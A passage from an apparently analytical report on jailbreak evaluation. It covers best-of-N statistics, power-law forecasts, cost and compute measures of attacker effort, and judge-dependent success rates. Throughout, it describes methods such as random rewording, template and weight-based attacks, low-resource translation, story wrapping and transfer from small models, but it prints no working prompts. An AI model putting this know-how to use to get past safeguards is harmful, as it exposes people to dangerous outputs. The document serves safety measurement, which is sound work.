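A hypothetical example shows how to read such figures. Suppose 1% of the possible wordings of a request succeed half the time, and the other 99% succeed once in 1,000 attempts. A random attempt then succeeds about 0.6% of the time. But about 83% of the successes come from the 1% of wordings that work well, so a prompt that has succeeded once will succeed again about 42% of the time when resent. That rate would be only 0.6% if all wordings were equally likely to succeed, and 100% if the wording alone determined the outcome.

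The measured rates lie between these extremes. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the method exploits randomness instead of discovering reliably harmful patterns. Most winning prompts are indeed unreliable, but chance in sampling cannot be the whole explanation. When *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* fitted curves to data that included these attempts, the highest success rate per attempt for any request was usually a value such as 1% or 10%. Winning prompts that succeed again 15% to 46% of the time must therefore have unusually favourable wordings.

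The results at temperature zero, where the sampler always picks the most likely token, support this reading. A resent prompt tended either to succeed nearly every time or to fail nearly every time. Roughly half of the prompts that had succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced harmful output even at this setting, while the rest had also needed the sampler to pick less likely tokens.

The researchers could not tell successful wordings from unsuccessful ones by reading them. They found no significant link between the kind of change and the subject of the request. When they gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts to describe, the descriptions did not distinguish the two.

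### How much depends on the request

Some requests worked within a few attempts, while others failed thousands of times. The number of attempts before the first success is a noisy measure of how difficult a request is, because it depends on a single event. If the first success comes on attempt 3,000, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 800.

Even so, requests ranked similarly in difficulty across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each needed, and the rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8. Separate runs on the same model, GPT-4o mini, correlated at only 0.78 and 0.86. Rankings from two different models were therefore nearly as similar as rankings from two runs of one model, so a request's rank depended largely on the request itself. Chang and colleagues found something similar when they compared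 models with different training data.

The model mattered more for the absolute number of attempts, which could differ by orders of magnitude between models for the same request. One version of Llama 3 8B was trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Its ranking of requests by difficulty correlated with those of other models at only 0.3 to 0.5, so the training seems to have changed which requests were hard rather than only making them all harder.

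### The power law and its puzzle

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the success rates of most models followed a simple curve:

−log(ASR@N) = *a* × N^(−*b*)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the negative natural log of the success rate is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about 1.9, and a constant factor like this means it follows a power law. If the pattern continued, the value at 100,000 attempts would be about 0.13, a success rate of 88%.

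The constant *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* sets its slope, which is how quickly further attempts raise the success rate. A defence that changes only *a* multiplies the attempts needed for any given success rate by the same number, whereas lowering *b* makes that number grow as the target success rate rises. A commenter in *best of n jailbreaking*, an online discussion of the paper, notes that circuit breakers changed the slope somewhat as well as the height.

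The researchers used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text models. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest success rates, partly because the calculation gave a probability of zero to every request that had not yet succeeded. When the researchers assumed small positive probabilities instead, the error for text requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, but the forecast for image requests to the same model came out 32 points too high. The forecast depends most on the probabilities assigned to requests that have not yet succeeded, and the test provides the least information about those requests.

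For any single request with a fixed chance *p* of success per attempt, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is faster than the observed power law. The average across requests falls more slowly because requests differ in difficulty.

Suppose half the requests in a test have *p* = 0.1 and half have *p* = 0.001. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average value, 0.0505.

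| Attempts | Easy half | Hard half | ASR for all requests | ASR if all had the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

Both sets of requests look the same after one attempt per request. After 100 attempts, the success rate is 55% in the mixed set and 99% in the uniform one. An average over attempts doesn't show this difference. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) reports such an average, a 3.4% success rate for 795,000 reworded prompts on Llama 3 8B.

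A real test set contains many levels of difficulty, not just two. After N attempts, nearly all requests with *p* well above 1/N have succeeded, and nearly all with *p* well below 1/N have not. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/N. With ten times as many attempts, requests with *p* a tenth as large start to succeed. The curve of ASR@N therefore shows how difficulty is distributed across the test set.

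*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that, under mild conditions, the average chance of failure after N attempts follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). For example, if *p* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be exactly 1/(N + 1), a power law with an exponent of about 1 when N is large. A smaller *b* means more very hard requests and a slower rise in the success rate. At *b* = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of failures.

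Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. Its success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. The test set had no requests with *p* close enough to zero to slow the rise in the average success rate. The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of requests, and adding a few very hard requests could change it for the same model.

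### Forecasting from 100 attempts per request

If the distribution of *p* determines the curve, a tester can estimate the distribution from a small test and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

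ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent α plays the same part as *b* above. With α and β both 1, *p* is spread evenly and the formula gives 1 − 1/N, very close to the exact result. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, it gives success rates of 73% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000.

In practice, Feng and colleagues make 100 attempts at each request, estimate α from the number of successes, and start from the success rate they have measured:

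ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/N)^α

Across twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges, the forecasts of the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) on the HarmBench requests were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, although its true success rate might be as high as 3%.

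The clearest example was random rewording of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, where the true attack success rate over 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) was 92.6% according to one judge. The simple method predicted 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89.4%. Their method's largest error, about 6 points, was for the same attack and model with the other judge. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, random rewording succeeded less often than a rival attack when each had one attempt, but more often when each had 15.

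The estimate of *p* here covers everything that varies between attempts, including the wording, the reply and the judge's verdict. It can forecast how often attempts will succeed, but it doesn't show which of these produced the successes. The judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and reported an apparent success rate of 100% when it checked only for refusal phrases and 50% when another model assessed the answers.

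### Counting wordings and replies separately

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the wording from the draw by using two numbers. N is now the number of variants of a request, each with its own random changes, and M is the number of completions, or replies, sampled for each variant. The chance of at least one success among the N × M replies follows in four steps:

1. For one variant of one request, each completion is harmful with probability *p*, so all M are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ᴹ.
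2. Averaging this over all possible variants gives the chance that a randomly chosen variant produces no harm.
3. Raising that average to the power N gives the chance that all N variants produce no harm.
4. Subtracting the result from 1 and averaging over the requests gives the attack success rate.

As a formula:

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over variants of (1 − *p*)ᴹ]ᴺ }

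With M = 1 this is the usual ASR@N. Comparing different splits of the same number of replies shows how much the wording matters. In the earlier invented example, where 1% of wordings succeed half the time and the rest once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 wordings with one reply each has a 45% chance of at least one success. A test of one wording with 100 replies has a 10% chance. If every wording succeeded at the average rate, both tests would have a 45% chance, so the gap is due entirely to differences between wordings.

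Biroli then proposes a formula for *p* itself, which comes from the physics of particles escaping over a barrier:

*p* = e^(−*s* − *h*/*T*)

Here *s* and *h* stand for two barriers to a harmful reply, *T* is the temperature, and *p* can't exceed 1. Each part of the formula has a different source.

| Part | What it belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The request | Resistance that stays the same however the request is worded |
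| Susceptibility | The request | How low the barriers of its variants tend to be |
| *h* | The wording | The extra barrier for one particular variant |
| Whether a completion is harmful, given *p* | The draw | Chance during generation |
| *T* | The sampling settings | How much the wording barrier counts |

All the barriers also depend on the trained model. Biroli describes one model on a whole set of requests with five parameters. Two are the average of *s*, which measures baseline safety, and its spread across requests. Two more are the average and spread of susceptibility on a logarithmic scale. The fifth is the correlation between *s* and susceptibility, which shows whether requests with a high fixed barrier also tend to be more susceptible to rewording.

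The main experiment tested two Qwen models on 400 harmful requests, with 100 variants of each request and 300 completions of each variant, for a total of 12 million replies per model. Smaller experiments covered three other models, and all five models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. In a test on one of the Qwen models, the formula used only five fitted parameters and matched the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two parameters separately for each request, which required 800 parameters, reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

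The fitted values suggest that models can reach similar failure rates in different ways. The next table applies the formula to a request with average parameters at temperature 1.

| Chance that the judge flags a completion | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable wording | 7% | 63% |
| Median wording | 5% | 0.4% |
| Average over all wordings | 5% | 8% |
| A prompt that has already succeeded once | 5% | 33% |

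On Gemma, the wording makes little difference, so success depends mostly on random sampling, and a prompt that worked once is hardly better than any other. On Llama, most wordings almost never work and a few work more often than not, so success depends mostly on happening to try one of those few. The average success rate alone doesn't show this difference, which matters for judging whether a harmful output is due to a particular prompt or to a risk that any prompt on the subject carries.

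Instruction tuning had a large effect on both barriers. Biroli applied perturbations of the same strength to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. For a typical request, the fitted chance that an attempt produced a flagged reply was about 49% for the base model and about 1% for the instruction-tuned one.

A model's internal activity gives further evidence that the wording has an effect of its own. Biroli trained a simple linear predictor on Qwen 2.5 3B's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The predictor explained 69% of the variation in success between variants of the same request, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of a variant's chance of success is therefore already fixed when generation begins, and the rest depends on the sampler's draws.

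The two barriers add up, so each could make up a share of the total, such as 40% for the fixed barrier and 60% for the wording. These shares would describe the resistance to a harmful output. They wouldn't measure what caused a harmful output that occurred, and they would leave out the random draw, which has no barrier of its own.

The percentages depend on both the attack and the judge. The five parameters change with the kind and strength of the perturbation, so they describe a model under one form of attack, not the model alone. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an ordinary user can't do, although a test that changed letters instead gave the same general pattern. The main judge was also lenient about what counted as harmful. In a blind human check of replies from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those the main judge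 had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli repeated the analysis of both Qwen models with the stricter judge and found higher barriers but a law of the same form.

### What temperature changes

In Biroli's formula, temperature acts on the wording barrier and leaves the fixed barrier alone. If *p*(1) is the probability at temperature 1, the probability at another temperature is

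*p*(*T*) = e^(−*s*(1 − 1/*T*)) × *p*(1)^(1/*T*)

For a variant with *s* = 1.8 that succeeds 5% of the time at temperature 1, the formula predicts a success rate of 1.5% at temperature 0.5 and 7.4% at temperature 1.5. If temperature acted on both barriers, the predictions would be 0.25% and 13.6%. Biroli measured 100 requests on one Qwen model at four other temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.5. The formula's errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the version in which temperature acts on both barriers.

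The result helps explain why lowering the temperature gave only limited protection in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. But the formula can't hold all the way down to a temperature of zero, because it implies that every variant with a wording barrier would fail there. They still found many successes at zero, and individual prompts tended to succeed nearly always or nearly never.

### Whether the power law is real

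Biroli's model also implies that the success rate does not follow a fixed power law. On the smaller Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 variants to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 variants, without levelling off. Using ten times as many variants reduces the number of failing requests by about a fifth at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

This doesn't contradict the theorem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which gives the condition for a power law but doesn't guarantee that real requests meet it. The two models differ in how many requests have a very small *p*. A Beta distribution has enough such requests to keep the exponent constant. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves far fewer near zero, so failures disappear faster and faster as N grows.

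Biroli compared this law with the Beta method from Feng and colleagues by fitting both to 100 variants and predicting the share of requests that would survive 10,000. The law's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models. The Beta method's were off by about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. Biroli's law also did better with the stricter judge.

The advantage may matter little for some tests. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 variants. Beyond that, fewer than one request in 1,000 had still not drawn a harmful reply, which is less than one request in a set of 400. Biroli's fit also used 300 completions of each variant, or 30,000 replies per request, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The fit shows that the law extends to new wordings, but not that using it would reduce the sampling a tester has to do. Feng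 and colleagues, by contrast, made their forecasts from 100 replies per request.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported another departure from the power law. They added deliberately crafted text to the requests instead of rewording them at random. Without the added text, the share of failures fell as a power law in the number of samples *k*. With it, the success rate on weaker models followed

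ASR@*k* ≈ 1 − *C* × *k*^(−ν) × e^(−μ*k*)

where *C*, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model, the requests and the attack. The last factor makes the failures fall exponentially once *k* is large. Halder and colleagues explain it by the safest requests in the set. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If a strong attack leaves even the safest request with some chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the exponential takes over. Llama 3.2 3B showed the change clearly, while a stronger model from the GPT family stayed close to a power law under attack.

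Biroli suggests a simpler reason for such a crossover: the set of requests is finite. In the example with two kinds of request, nearly all the easy ones have succeeded after about 100 attempts, and the share of failures is then 0.5 × 0.999ᴺ, a pure exponential. The share of failures in any finite set eventually becomes exponential, as long as the hardest request has some chance of succeeding. In Biroli's data, the exponential began at around 100 variants on the smaller Qwen model with the lenient judge. With the stricter judge, which made the requests harder, it had not appeared by 10,000. In random subsets of the requests, the exponential began earlier when the subset was smaller, as it should if it depends on the size of the set.

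This is good evidence about random perturbation, but it doesn't settle the question for crafted text. A strong attack raises *p* for the hardest request in the set, so both explanations predict that a stronger attack will make the exponential begin sooner. A better test would keep the crafted text the same and add many more requests. If Biroli is right, the crossover should move to larger *k* as harder requests enter the set. If the attack leaves no request safe, the crossover should eventually stop moving. Until someone runs that test, an exponential fall in failures may show only that the set lacks harder requests.

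## Measuring the effort needed to obtain a harmful output

Best-of-N tests measure effort by the number of attempts, but an attempt can be one automatic message or an afternoon of expert work. Testers therefore also measure elicitation effort, which is the hours, money or computation an attacker uses to obtain a harmful output. The result depends on the attacker's skill and on how much of the harmful content the attacker already had.

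People also use effort as evidence about causes. If a user had to work hard to get a harmful output, the model may seem to have contributed less to it. Whether that follows depends on the kind of effort measured.

### Attempts and expert hours

Attempts are easy to count, and the count allows a fair comparison between models if the attackers and the requests are similar. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which people try to obtain harmful outputs from anonymous models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a November 2026 contest involving 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3%, or about one in 330, for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4%, or about one in 9, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

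Hours of expert work include some of the thinking between attempts, which a count of attempts leaves out. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about 10 minutes to find universal jailbreaks for one model and over 7 hours for another released six months later. Universal jailbreaks work across most harmful requests in a domain.

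The ratio of about 40 between these times is hard to interpret because they measure different tasks. On the earlier model, the team spent the 10 minutes applying a public attack it already knew. The 7 hours presumably went mostly into finding an attack that worked. Safeguards that stop known attacks are still a real improvement.

Jailbreak times also varied with the type of harm. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content, which Davies attributed to companies concentrating their safeguards on a few dangerous subjects. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours. The team eventually jailbroke every model it tested.

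Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". His team developed better methods each time the defences improved, so an hour is not a fixed unit of effort. A new model that took as many hours to break as an old one would probably be harder to attack, because the attackers had become more skilled in the meantime.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures effort in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of several leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Three automatic judges had to agree that a reply complied, answered the actual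 request and contained enough of the harmful details the researchers had listed in advance.

The search had four steps:

1. A program combined known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand.
2. The researchers tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain and kept it for any domain where it worked on at least 4.
3. They tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
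4. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. A candidate that worked on at least 54 was a universal jailbreak.

The quick test on 8 requests saves most of the money. A candidate that works on 10% of requests has about a 0.5% chance of passing it, while one that works on 75% has about a 97% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
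|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over about $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over about $14,000 if one exists |

The average cost is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the whole random search on Grok 4.5 cost roughly $3,650. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak, and wants to be sure that it is reliable, faces a different price. Timm and colleagues estimated this as follows:

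cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

They also corrected for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten separate ideas. The next table gives their estimates for the two models for which they found universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
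| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The two calculations can give considerably different results. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. By the other calculation, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains where the search found anything. The cost also depends on the attacker's method, and skipping the quick test would make a jailbreak about 5 to 11 times as expensive. However, the models' ranking stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

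These prices cover only what the provider charges for using the model, not the cost of building the search program, the operator's time or the risk that the provider notices and closes the account. They may also be too high for someone who has the program, because the judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a sample. FAR.AI describes its dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful instructions were accurate, so a successful jailbreak might still have given an attacker bad advice.

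### Why a floor of $14,000 does not prove safety

The average cost per universal jailbreak is undefined for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the search found no universal jailbreaks. Their $14,000 figure is a censored value, meaning that the search ended before finding one. Similarly, a medical study that follows patients for five years can record only that those still alive at the end survived for more than five years.

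To estimate the floor, Timm and colleagues replaced the zero in their formula with about 3, the same 95% limit that applies to a test with no harmful replies. If 3 in every 1,000 random candidates worked, an attacker would need to try about 333 on average. The floor is the estimated effort needed to try that many.

Even if that calculation is right, an attacker could succeed for much less, because the floor applies to the average cost. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, trying 100 candidates would cost about $4,300, less than a third of the floor, and give the attacker a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

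The floor also can't be used to compare models that the search failed to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a floor of $14,200 in every domain, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same floor for biological requests. A larger search that still found nothing would raise the floor even though the model had not changed.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker searches at random among the same techniques. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies. These methods require more resources to run, but the researchers expect them to be especially effective against the most resistant models.

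There was already evidence that skilled people could find jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with that jailbreak and restored access on July 1, and FAR.AI tested the repaired version two weeks later. The repair may have closed the only serious gap, but a search that found nothing can't prove that it did.

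More recent tests of newer models report success rates instead of prices. Gray Swan estimated that a single jailbreak attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also tests whether refusals hold under common attacks.

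A model can have no known universal jailbreak and still give harmful answers on a few percent of attempts. An attacker who wants one harmful answer can keep trying different prompts, whereas a universal jailbreak must work on three quarters of the requests in a domain. A single harmful output is therefore not necessarily hard to obtain just because a universal jailbreak is hard to find.

### Computation

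Prices depend on what providers charge, and hours depend on who is working. The number of arithmetic operations in an attack is the same on any hardware, so Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used it to compare attacks that work in very different ways. Passing text through a model takes approximately this much computation:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters would use about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The researchers added up the operations in every step of an attack, including those of any second model that helped write the prompts.

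They then drew a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. The vertical axis shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far, and the horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per request. The curve shows how much risk each increase in computation adds as the attacker's budget grows from one step to ten. The main summary figure is the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

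The next table compares a low-effort attack, which uses ready-made templates, with a high-effort one, which uses the model's weights to improve the prompt. Another language model judged the replies to 200 requests.

| Model | Templates: success within 10 steps | Templates: trillion operations to reach 50% | Weights: success within 10 steps | Weights: trillion operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
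| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

With templates, attacks on the two Qwen2.5 models had almost the same success rate after ten steps, but reaching 50% took nearly three times as much computation on the larger model. "Not reached" is another censored value, since it means only that the attack had succeeded on fewer than half the requests when the researchers stopped.

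The extra safety training made the model slightly harder to attack with templates but much easier to attack through its weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural-language prompts, whereas the attack through the weights produces unusual token sequences. The effort on the safety-trained model also varied by a factor of about five between types of harm. Harassment took the most computation and cybercrime the least, so a single effort figure for a model would hide differences between types of harm as well as between attacks.

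Computation is also an imperfect measure of resistance, because it increases with model size. The attack on the weights took 20 times as many operations on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model, rather than from needing more steps. On a hosted service, the provider does that computation and the attacker pays whatever the provider charges.

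A large ratio can also correspond to a small amount of computation. The attacks on the weights took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip for all 200 requests, or at most about 3 minutes per request. Twenty times as much computation would deter few attackers if the total were still a few minutes.

### Attacker skill

How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend on the attacker's expertise. In FAR.AI's test, 6% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Expertise made each candidate about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Each attempt cost the same in dollars for everyone, so the dollar cost doesn't reflect the effort of acquiring this expertise.

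Competition results show large differences between people, but these reflect persistence as well as skill. Gray Swan reports that in tests of 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants obtained any harmful output, and those 1,179 had more than 157,000 successes in total. Some of the others may have stopped after a few attempts.

Language models can take the attacker's place in a more controlled experiment. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so they would not refuse. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

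Attackers' success rate rose almost linearly with their scores. For each target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's. It declined slowly while the attacker was more capable than the target, then quickly once the target was more capable. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training.

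Panfilov and colleagues concluded that human testers would become less effective as models improved. They also warned that each new open model could make existing systems easier to attack. The effort needed to jailbreak a model can therefore fall after its release, even if the model doesn't change.

Davies found a much weaker relationship between capability and resistance. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted human attackers. The two results could be consistent if those attackers were still more capable than all the models, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat in that range.

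FAR.AI's results are harder to reconcile with the forecast. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far more capable than the models that Panfilov and colleagues tested, yet a program found universal jailbreaks for both by randomly combining techniques that people had invented. Greater capability may protect a model against an attacker who tries to outwit it in conversation, but not against an automatic search.

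### What the prompt already contains

Measures of effort also leave out how much of the harmful content the attacker supplied. Suppose a judge has a list of ten dangerous details and counts how many appear in the reply. One prompt contains none of them, and the reply gives eight. Another prompt contains seven, and the reply repeats those and adds one. Both replies score eight out of ten, but the model contributed all eight details in the first case and only one in the second.

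A tester could subtract the details that were already in the prompt. Subtraction would have made little difference in FAR.AI's test, because the jailbreaks were generic and could not contain the answers to 72 different questions. It would also miss some kinds of help. If an attacker lists five possible methods and the model correctly identifies the one that works, the reply contains no new details, but it may save the attacker months.

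In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of its four scores, capability gain, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The score is lower if the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Finding the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have greatly increased an attacker's capability. The same output today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. Capability gain is therefore useful for judging danger, but a low score doesn't show that the prompt caused the output or that the model was unwilling to produce it.

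### Finding a jailbreak and reusing it

Anthropic's draft also separates how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak from how much work it takes to use one that the attacker already has. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The distinction matters because many people can use a jailbreak that only one person had to find. If finding it costs *F*, each use costs *r* and people use it to obtain *n* harmful outputs, then

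cost per harmful output = *F*/*n* + *r*

If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 10 cents to use, obtaining a single harmful output with it costs $14,000.10. If people use it to obtain 10,000 outputs, the average cost falls to $1.50 per output. The time needed also varies, since the person who found the jailbreak may have spent weeks on it and others can copy and paste it in a minute.

Sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. But providers don't always block them. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in the domains tested.

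Some jailbreaks also work on models they were not designed for. In a public competition described in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15% to 50% of successful attacks on AI agents transferred to other models, depending on the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised prompts on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then used them on one with 8 billion, where the prompts succeeded on 15% of requests. An attacker can therefore optimise prompts on a small model at home and send the target only the finished versions.

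The $58 and $278 on FAR.AI's leaderboard are the costs of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's search program. A user who copies a jailbreak from a forum pays only to reuse it, which could cost a few cents on either model.

### Whether high effort reduces the model's part

Suppose a user made 10,000 attempts before a model produced a harmful output. The developer might argue that the user is mainly responsible for the output because it took so much effort to obtain. This argument is partly right. If success took thousands of attempts, the probability of a harmful reply, *d*(*x*), was probably low for most of the prompts the user tried. So many attempts are also evidence that the user intended to get a harmful output.

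A crafted prompt and a vulnerable model can both be necessary for the same harmful output, however long the prompt took to write, so greater effort doesn't show that the model had a smaller share in the output. FAR.AI tried the same 1,000 random candidate jailbreaks on every model, and 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none were for Claude Fable 5. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come mainly from the models as served.

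"As served" matters here because much of the resistance may come from filters. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. If obtaining a harmful output takes a lot of effort in such a case, that is evidence that the product is well protected, but it shows little about what the model would have written without the filter.

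Automation further weakens the inference from effort, because a large number of attempts may represent very little human work. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 attempts by hand would take about 83 hours, but a program can make them overnight. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in its tests.

The effort spent finding a jailbreak may matter for judging the person who found it, but it can't change what the model contributed to the reply. Suppose one person spends seven hours finding a prompt, and a thousand others paste it into the same model and receive similar harmful replies. If effort reduced the model's part, the model would have contributed less to the finder's output than to everyone else's, even though the model and the prompt were identical.

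A harmful output may also require no special effort. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 harmful requests ten times in plain form, to imitate someone who repeats a question. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests harmfully at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. A single success could be a judge's error. If the one for GPT-5.6 Sol was real, a user could have obtained that answer with at most ten messages, although FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for that model would cost over $14,000.

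Those requests were openly harmful, so they don't show how often someone with an innocent question would get a harmful answer. An output that an attacker would need a million attempts to obtain might still reach thousands of people each week on a very large service, each after sending one ordinary message.

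## What safety tests can conclude and should report

Most jailbreak tests report a single attack success rate, which readers use to rank models, attacks or safeguards. But the rate also depends on the judge, the number of attempts and the choice of requests. Changing any of these can reverse a ranking even when the models are unchanged.

### How the judge changes the ranking

In the experiments for *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. They scored the replies with three judges:

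- a keyword search, which counted a success if it found no refusal phrase from a fixed list
- a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies
- the language model Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether a reply refused, how specific it was and how convincing

The table gives the success rates of three attacks, averaged over the models.

| Attack | Keyword search | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
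|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrapping it in a science-fiction story (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
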